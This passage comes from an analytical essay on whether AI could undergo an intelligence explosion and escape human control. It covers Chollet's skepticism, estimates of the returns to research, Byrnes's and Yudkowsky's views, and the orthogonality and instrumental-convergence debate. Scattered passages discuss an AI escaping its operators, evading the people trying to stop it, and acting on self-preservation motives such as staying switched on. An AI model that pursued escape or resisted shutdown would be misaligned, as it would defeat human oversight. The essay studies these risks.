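The assumption that L is proportional to A is also open to doubt. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that identical copies lack the new ideas and different training that each additional human researcher brings. A co-author replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that hires more humans has to settle for progressively less talented ones. The critic accepted that a few copies of a talented engineer would help, but predicted that a company staffed only by copies would be a "literal groupthink factory",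 because every copy would have the same blind spots.

The quantity that grows in this model is not intelligence in Chollet's sense. A rises when software does the same research with less computing power, even if the software still needs a million examples to learn anything. Toby Ord remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labor, rather than of intelligence. A skeptic who holds an efficiency-based theory of intelligence could accept every line of the table and still deny that the machines were becoming more intelligent.

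### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers record every test of a proposed change. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill count published papers in several fields of AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli examines how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. By a pooled estimate, this requirement has fallen about 2.5-fold per year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

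| Estimate | What improved | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI software at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Economists have put the figure for the whole American economy at about 0.32. Estimates for software are much higher, some below 1 and some above it. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if the returns stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else slowed it.

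I wouldn't put much weight on any single row. Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data flawed, because a count of papers on language misses ideas that came from computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that all the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth, in which case the true returns are lower. Other gaps, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training, could mean the true returns are higher.

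Tadepalli also includes Thorstad's bottleneck in the model. For an explosion to happen, the share of research tasks that only humans can do must also shrink fast enough. If that share stays at one-tenth, the gain from automating the rest soon runs out, as Thorstad says, but the limit keeps rising if the share falls to a hundredth and then a thousandth. Recent trends suggest that this second condition is easier to meet than the first. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

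### The objection from fixed computing power

All of these calculations treat research as if it were only thinking. But AI researchers also run experiments, which use computing power. Doubling the number of automated researchers on the same machines doesn't double the computing power available for experiments, which is a concrete example of Chollet's bottleneck.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much holding computing power fixed would reduce the returns to research. AI companies appear to spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and one-third on people. In a standard economic model, labor therefore accounts for only a third of the effect of extra research input, so the returns are divided by three when computing power is held fixed. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other estimates also fall below 1. In the first case in the table above,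 each doubling would then take 1.23 times as long as the last instead of 0.93 times.

Dividing by three is right only if researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers the other cases. If thinking is a good substitute for experiments, the original condition applies and the fixed stock of computers doesn't prevent an explosion. If it is a poor substitute, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, but if they did, human researchers could have set one off without AI.

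Nobody knows which alternative is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers have had some success in extrapolating from very small ones. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two researchers at the evaluation group METR, lists possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing power. It concludes that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming and that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to give researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and measure how much the researchers discover.

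### Impossible or slow

Two of Chollet's arguments would rule out an intelligence explosion at any speed if they worked. One relies on the no free lunch theorem, and the other claims that an AI, like a person, cannot design something more intelligent than itself. These are weaker than his arguments about bodies, bottlenecks and the difficulty of science, but those, like Thorstad's, concern only the rate of improvement. Aaronson made this complaint in 2017, when he wrote that Chollet's essay contained some valuable critiques but came nowhere near what computer scientists require of an impossibility proof.

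Ord gives a stricter result, though it rules out less than Chollet wanted. He considers how long each pass through the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps build. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, the level of AI cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Training runs can now last three months or more. If every generation took three months and was twice as good as the one before, AI would improve 16-fold per year at a steady exponential rate. If the improvements themselves grew, from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold, progress would accelerate enormously, but the level of AI would remain finite. Bostrom's 18-month curve would be wrong, but people living through such rapid progress would have little reason to feel reassured.

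Physical limits also guarantee that growth will stop, but the important question is where. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching them, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It also guesses that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Yudkowsky argues that limits don't make growth harmless, just as a supernova is dangerous even though it is not infinitely hot.

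Thorstad explains that if powerful AI emerges gradually, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to notice what is going wrong, so it is harder to see how one system could take control of everything. Anyone who still predicts a catastrophe has to explain how machines could cause it with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money and influencing people. This makes arguments about loss of control harder to defend, but it affects arguments about misuse much less, since a person who wants help with a weapon doesn't need the system to improve itself.

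## The view that broad enough training can replace efficient learning

Critics of efficiency-based skepticism reply that a machine doesn't need to learn efficiently if it has already practiced nearly everything people do, because it would seldom encounter anything new. Chollet's formula would give such a machine a score close to zero, yet it could do most jobs and cause a lot of harm.

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to Chollet that language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether any given example lies outside their training data. He asked why, if everything lies inside that data, it matters that the models would fail outside it.

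Chollet answered that nobody can train a system on every situation it will face, because the world changes every day. Many insects survive with behavior fixed by their genes. If human life were equally predictable, we would have evolved fixed behavior too, but we are born with little knowledge and a strong ability to learn.

This shows that an individual's life is full of novelty, but it shows less about a system that learns from the records of millions of people. When a problem is new to one programmer or chemist, another has often already written about it. Patel asked when a programmer who only retrieved stored templates would get stuck at work. Chollet thought the boss would notice "probably on the first day". But he also accepted that memorization could automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the same kinds of situation keep turning up. So he objects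 to stored skill mainly because it goes out of date.

Patel and Chollet also disagreed about what counts as new. Patel mentioned that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Patel complained that whenever a model handles something new, Chollet calls it interpolation, which means filling in between known examples. Chollet replied that if interpolation could handle every kind of novelty, language models would already be AGI.

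I think Patel's complaint matters more for safety than for the definition of intelligence. If a model can use stored templates to handle a language it has never seen, it may also be able to use them to handle much of what its operators would do to stop it. A skeptic who attributes each success to stored templates can still claim that the model isn't intelligent, but that claim then offers less reassurance about catastrophic risk.

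Chollet's best example of a gap was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A system that had learned the general method would handle every shift equally well. But a developer could close this gap by training on all 25 shifts.

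### What the ARC Prize organizers concede

By January 2026, the skeptics had accepted part of the critics' case. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, grant that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. They still find that the models' reasoning depends on knowledge coverage in a way that human reasoning does not. But they conclude that developers can reliably automate a field, without any new science, if it meets two conditions:

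1. The model's training data contain enough knowledge about it.
2. The task provides feedback that a machine can check.

Feedback lets a system test and revise its proposed solutions, and these repeated attempts can make up for some lack of insight. The company Poetiq built a harness (the software around a model) that does this with Gemini 3 Pro. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles, from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose nearly 40-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

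Broad training also seems to have covered ARC itself. Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the correct ARC color for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but they can't tell how much it raised the score. This makes the test a poor measure of fluid intelligence, but the critics see it as another case of broad training succeeding where efficient learning was supposed to be necessary.

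After this concession, the remaining dispute is over which dangerous tasks meet both conditions. Breaking into a computer program often does, because programmers have written a great deal about it and one can check whether an attempt worked. Deceiving a suspicious supervisor meets the second condition poorly, because the supervisor may hide their suspicions. Chollet and colleagues add that collecting knowledge and building automatic checks is expensive, so many problems that developers could automate are not yet worth the cost.

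### A task with 100 steps

An invented example shows how much coverage can achieve. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single failed step ruins it. Each step has a 99% chance of being familiar. The system succeeds at 99.9% of familiar steps but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. If c is coverage, f is the success rate on familiar steps and u is the rate on unfamiliar steps, the chance of completing the task is

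$$P = \left[\, c f + (1-c)\,u \,\right]^{100}$$

Here the bracket equals 0.991, and P is about 40%. The table varies the coverage and the success rate on unfamiliar steps.

| Coverage | Success on unfamiliar steps | Whole task, one try | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 40% | over 99% |
| 99% | 80% | 74% | over 99% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 84% | over 99% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
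| 90% | 80% | 12% | 72% |

Two systems illustrate the critics' argument. The first becomes four times as good at unfamiliar steps and completes the task 74% of the time. The second gets no better at them, but its developer widens the training until only one step in a thousand is unfamiliar, and it completes the task 84% of the time.

The last two rows support the skeptics' view. When a tenth of the steps are unfamiliar, a system that adapts poorly almost never finishes, and better adaptation raises its chances several hundredfold. Operators who keep changing the conditions are trying to move the system from the first row to the fourth.

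The last column assumes that the tries are independent and that different steps are unfamiliar each time. If the same steps stay unfamiliar, the figure in the first row drops to about 75%. A task with three unfamiliar steps then has only a 7% chance of success in ten tries, because the system faces the same three unfamiliar steps on every try.

Retrying also works only when a system can tell that it has failed, loses little by failing, and faces the same situation afterward. A program searching for a mathematical proof can fail a thousand times without consequence, and so can an attacker who practices on a private copy of the target's software. But a single failure may end the attempt if it alerts someone who can respond, such as a bank that notices a strange transfer and freezes the account. A system that tried to escape its operators' control and failed would probably lose the access it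 needed for a second try. Many plans combine private rehearsal of the difficult parts with a single real attempt, and the rehearsal can make some of the unfamiliar steps familiar.

### Gaps in what models can do

The best recent evidence of gaps comes from a test of easy questions, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 136 questions with three close variants of each, 544 in all. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

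Retries would fix only some of these failures. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Real systems therefore seem to fall between the two versions of the ten-try calculation.

The gaps are also narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. Chollet's theory predicts this kind of failure. But 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, which may have more to do with weak image processing than with poor adaptation.

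Two further details support the critics. Individual human testers, who had one try each rather than 16, got 91% of the original questions right, so the best models' single-try scores compare well with theirs. The questions also date from May to July 2026, when Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one existing model had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models in the study came out after that work ended, and the best of them had few gaps left.

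Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of Krakauer and colleagues' paper on emergence, puts more weight on such failures in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). For example, she cites an arithmetic problem about kiwis that includes the irrelevant detail that five of them were rather small. Apple researchers found that such details made models do much worse. Those results date from 2025 or earlier, and results on the text questions in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the best models have since become much more reliable, though not perfectly so.

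Mitchell's argument about jobs is harder to answer with a newer test. She writes that a job is more than a set of separate tasks, because the person doing it has to understand how the tasks fit together and adapt as things change. In the example above, all 100 steps could be familiar while the choice of which to take next is unfamiliar.

### Skill beyond the training data

Two results from late 2026 don't fit an assumption both sides have made so far, that a system performs well within the range of its training and fails outside it.

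The first comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. No developer could have trained a model on these proofs, because they did not exist yet. Only 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the work was not mostly a search for them.

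A skeptic can reply that mathematics meets both of the ARC Prize conditions unusually well, because it has a huge literature and software can check a proof. Failure also does little harm. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems to get those 372 results, 42% of which came with a complete machine-checked proof. That is about one success for every eleven problems, a rate that would be too low for a crime such as burglary, where failure can lead to arrest.

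The proofs also reuse known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick of his, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But Sauer also calls the solutions deeply creative, and repeats the common wisdom that human mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas". Chollet himself told Patel that the more demanding kind of reasoning builds a new program from pieces of existing ones, and applying one trick to two very different problems looks a lot like that.

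The second result is closer to an experiment. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at breaking into software as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's exercises. It trained a version without either, kept the ordinary programming work, and compared that version with one trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real programs. Each version received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

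Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing the material reduced the success rate only from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had a success rate of 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

The new model probably retained some knowledge of security from K3's original training, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training, and the removal applied to later stages of training. But K3 had that knowledge too and did far worse. The most likely explanation is that general programming practice taught the new model to apply that knowledge to flaws too recent for it to have memorized many of the attacks.

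Neither skill can be mere recall, so both results are a problem for the skeptics, who can no longer count on a system to fail outside its training examples. The results are also a problem for the critics, because if models can do things that nobody trained them to do, broad training has not simply replaced the ability to handle new problems, and may have produced some of it. The training data is then a poor guide to what a model can do, and a developer can't reliably make the model safe by deleting a dangerous subject from the data. Neither result measures skill-acquisition efficiency, because both models had enormous amounts of training. ARC-AGI-3 addresses that efficiency more directly by testing learning in unfamiliar games.

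### Odd errors and general ability

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the same kind of system can prove famous theorems and miscount coffee mugs without contradiction. They think this seems contradictory only to someone who imagines intelligence as a single scale, on which failing an easy question puts a system below everyone who passes it. Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they hold that possible goals and environments are so numerous that any way of combining them into one score is arbitrary. A system built very differently from a brain should have different blind spots. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence.

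*Humanity's First Exam* fits this account. The types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. The human testers were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to impressive successes. A high IQ score doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities, and likewise proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show that a model could outwit the people trying to switch it off.

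Their argument is about whether a system is intelligent, but whether it is dangerous depends on where its blind spots are. Miscounting mugs hardly matters to someone who wants help writing malicious code, but a similar error could ruin an experiment in a laboratory run by robots. A strange mistake can also wreck a long plan the system could otherwise carry out, particularly if it gets only one try. Operators could exploit such mistakes if they knew which to expect. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so a trick that stops one model may work on many others until their developers train them to avoid the mistake.

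## The view that efficient learners are the real danger

Some of the people most worried about AI agree with the skeptics that today's systems lack an important ability. They expect that someone will eventually build a system that has it, and that people will be unable to control that system.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this idea of intelligence in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), nine years before replying to Chollet's essay. The definition starts from optimization, which means steering the future toward outcomes one prefers. If only a fraction p of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power in bits is

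$$-\log_2 p$$

Reaching the best thousandth of outcomes takes about 10 bits of optimization power, and reaching the best millionth takes about 20. Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing this power by the resources used, and adds that an intelligence must work in many domains. A bee can't build a dam and a beaver can't build a hive, but a person who has watched both can strengthen a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection produced both animals, so it works across domains, but only by running millions of real experiments, and Yudkowsky calls it unbelievably stupid by human standards.

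Yudkowsky and Chollet agree about many cases, including Deep Blue, but Chollet measures efficiency by the information a system uses, while Yudkowsky is more concerned with computing power. Chollet's intelligent system also produces skills that people can use for their own purposes, while Yudkowsky's steers the world toward what it prefers. A reader of the 2008 post objected that a machine could be intelligent even if it only worked out the best plan for a user's goals, much like Karnofsky's tool. A definition of intelligence can't settle whether real systems will have goals of their own, so Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to expect them.

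The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing by "resources" because output depends on many kinds of input that don't add up to a single quantity. Another reader imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources to think like a second-grader. Dividing by resources ranks the phone higher, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by suggesting that anyone interested in raw impact should talk about optimization power directly. On that account, a system's danger depends on its total power, and efficiency matters because an efficient system gains so much from additional resources.

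The essay's most useful example for the safety debate is a tiger, which will chase a person who runs and wait under a tree that the person climbs, but has no defense against poisoned meat. Kasparov could likewise have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table. Both examples are very close to the skeptics' premise that a fixed program fails when people change the conditions. Yudkowsky accepts the premise for narrow systems, but a machine that understood more domains than people do would put people in the tiger's position.

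The argument for human extinction requires two more claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that such a machine would have a reason to take resources that people need.

### What Byrnes thinks language models lack

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the nonprofit Astera Institute, defends a more recent version of this view. In 2023, he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who expects large language models to stop improving before they can transform the world. He was annoyed that so many people inferred from this expectation that worrying about AI was foolish.

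In June 2026, Byrnes stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, since each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but they are not going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would stay at 50% however much their chess improved. He now claims that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter.

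Byrnes has to say which abilities he means before a new benchmark record can refute this claim, and he described them in early 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Over thousands of years, humans invented science, technology and the world economy without outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models sealed in a data center for as long would do anything similar. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever it works out after training has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Byrnes accepts that a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but he denies that it could spend months building on it without changing its weights.

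The mathematical proofs of late 2026 count somewhat against Byrnes's view but don't refute it, because each solved a problem that humans had already posed. The ability he thinks language models lack only partly overlaps with skill-acquisition efficiency. He told Shapira that language models need about ten thousand lifetimes of data and that future AI will need much less, but he is more impressed by what people can do with no examples, such as inventing mathematics.

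One reader of Byrnes's post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) thought he was defining learning too narrowly. The reader argued that a system that filled a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks would have learned something even if its weights never changed. The reader also pointed to work by the company Sakana on instantly updating a model from a document. If such methods work well enough, developers could add continual learning to language models, and Byrnes would be wrong about the models' limits.

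### Why a better learner might be ruthless

Byrnes thinks today's models are fairly friendly because they get most of their ability from imitating people. A system that goes far beyond human knowledge has nobody to imitate, so it has to try things and keep whatever leads to the desired result. Byrnes expects this process to favor ruthlessness unless somebody finds a way to build in kindness. He is looking for one in the human brain, since it also learns from results and most people still care about others. When Shapira pressed him for a probability of catastrophe, he reluctantly chose 90%.

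He would expect the same drift in a language model modified to keep learning. A comment on another of his posts, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), notes that nobody knows how quickly reinforcement learning reduces a model's trained niceness. If it does so quickly, the danger he describes could arise with current methods.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human brain, whose design fits in a small genome and has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savanna. With it, people can learn to farm, run a company or steer an unfamiliar robot. An AI with such a design could learn the work of a new industry as a person does, so engineers would not need to adapt it to each one.

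Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar gap in November 2025, saying that models generalize far worse than people. He pictured a superintelligence as a very fast learner rather than a machine that already knows how to do every job. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that knows nothing about cryptocurrency but understands it better than any human expert after a day of study. A safety test of such a system could quickly go out of date, because the system might fail at a dangerous task during the test and learn to do it within days.

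Byrnes's estimates are extreme. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. He also guesses that going from the first version that looks important to superintelligence would take no more than two years and about 30 person-years of research. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and governments would gain little by monitoring the largest data centers.

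A comment under the post gives good reasons to expect a slower transition. Before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will probably train a weaker, less efficient version on a large cluster and combine it with language models. Byrnes compares his future AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and Go, which he says needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. The commenter estimates that this step takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power in Go, and adds that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. The speed of the transition is the least well-supported part of Byrnes's case, but a slower transition would still end with a machine that can adapt to what its operators do.

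### Whether language models are dangerous enough already

Byrnes is much less certain about language models than about their successors. Shapira suggested that a lack of novelty offers little protection, since models can already write almost any software and there may be well-known ways to destroy the world. Byrnes agreed that models might be able to take over without the ability they lack. He first said he leaned toward thinking they do need it, but a little later said that perhaps he should just say he didn't know.

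Byrnes does think that language models could not wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves. He also warns against generalizing from their success at programming, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized training material and have worked especially hard on code, but are not deliberately training models to seize power. This is a reasonable point, but training in one subject can improve skills in another. Moonshot AI found that ordinary programming practice seemed to make Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking. Byrnes encourages others to work on language model safety, and says he concentrates on later systems because he can't work on everything.

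### How long a missing ingredient delays the risk

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that dangerous AI could arrive almost as soon as people who believe in language models expect, even if the skeptics are right that language models will never learn efficiently. Many people conclude from the same premise that dangerous AI must be decades away.

Alexander's estimate relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if t years have passed since the last major advance, the chance that the next one arrives within x years is

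$$\frac{x}{x+t}$$

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, and Alexander puts the start of modern deep learning in 2010. The table applies the formula to both and to an older advance from Alexander's timeline.

| Size of the advance still needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
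| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| As big as the multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses only the first two rows. The brain is a neural network, so he expects the first human-level AI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a more basic discovery should use the last row, which gives a good chance that the wait will be several decades. The rule also uses no information about AI and extrapolates from a single interval. It is a fair reply to people who are sure a new approach is far off, but it gives little reason to be confident of any particular date.

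A 25% chance within five years still leaves a 75% chance of a longer wait. One reader complained that people worried about AI defend the lower figure in arguments but live as though catastrophe were almost certain.

Alexander also thinks AI companies have little reason to look for a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, they will try the alternatives researchers have already proposed and use their existing computers to scale up whatever works. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling, so the next approach could spread faster.

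The new approach might be hard to sell at first, though. Another reader imagined an AI agent that keeps learning on the job but learns 100 times more slowly than a person. It would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee picks up in five or ten, so few companies would want it. Weak demand might discourage investment and delay the breakthrough. It might also mean the public sees little of the new approach until it is nearly as efficient as a person.

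Readers of Byrnes's 2025 post also disagreed about the delay. One was relieved by the idea that language models might fail, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the relevant experiments. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the second reader expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. But this reader thought cheap computing alone justified at most about a 25% chance of success within ten years.

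AI might also help to find the missing ingredient. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover it by themselves and expects them to remain research tools like search engines. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show that an important and possibly simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis. Finding a new kind of AI may be harder than finding a proof, since no software can immediately check the answer, but the result casts doubt on Byrnes's comparison with search engines. If he has underestimated language models as researchers, the more dangerous system he expects could arrive sooner than the 5 to 25 years he predicted.

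### What this means for the skeptics

If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, the skeptics' argument is reassuring only about present systems, and Byrnes is not sure it does even that much. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace language models with something better often describe their work in safe-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but doing the most dangerous kind of AI research. The same criticism applies to competitions that reward efficient learning, including ARC Prize's. A machine that matched people's efficiency at learning new tasks would be a success by Chollet's standard, but its operators could no longer count on unfamiliar situations to stop it.

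## Whether arguments for loss of control assume general intelligence

The best-known argument that people could lose control of AI rests on two claims about goals, and neither is about how fast a system learns. If the argument works for a highly skilled system that learns slowly or not at all, skeptics have to show that people who tried to stop such a system would succeed, because showing that today's systems lack intelligence wouldn't answer the argument.

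### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The older of the two claims is instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he illustrated the point with a chess-playing machine. The machine can't play while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to stay on.

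*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the claim its usual form, which is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources if doing so had no drawbacks, because it could use them to recheck the count.

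His other claim, the orthogonality thesis, allows for a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often replace it with a much stronger claim about what is likely.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition is based on performance. A system could have the skill because it learns quickly or because its developers gave it an enormous amount of training, and the argument would be the same either way.

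The orthogonality thesis also still applies if intelligence is defined as efficient learning, since a fast learner can learn to cure people or to poison them. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* even uses the word "efficiency" in preference to "intelligence", though it means effective problem-solving rather than fast learning. Chollet's view that intelligence is only a tool is close to the same thesis. He is reassured that intelligence would then bring no goals of its own, while Bostrom is alarmed that it would bring no good ones.

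### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

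Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, while a merely instrumental one would work only on the problem its designers had set. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

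Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved Go program. People who warn of catastrophe assume the program could work out that it can't win if it is switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

The meaning of "intelligence" does change. In a 2014 book, Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which is broader than the planning skill in his 2012 paper. But this change defeats the argument only if no single meaning works in both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both.

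Häggström's reason is that a machine needs a standard for comparing goals. If a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will judge the two goals by which leads to more paperclips, and it will usually keep the one it has. It might switch under pressure, for example if a stronger machine offered it a mountain of paperclips in return. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "fewer wins at Go", it would reject the idea as false, just as a clever person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

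Häggström doubts but doesn't exclude one exception, which would require three things to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a related step, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

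Häggström makes the stronger argument in the exchange about ethics. A better model of the world will include more facts, such as that a machine can't win while it is off, but it doesn't by itself give the machine a new standard for judging them.

Müller and Cannon have a stronger point about how a Go program could come to consider banks and power supplies at all. DeepMind's AlphaGo represented nothing outside the board. Müller and Cannon think moving from a narrow problem to a wider one takes general intelligence. But training can also supply the wider view, since it exposes a language model to text about banks, bribes and off switches before anyone gives the model a task. Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

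### A planner that cannot learn

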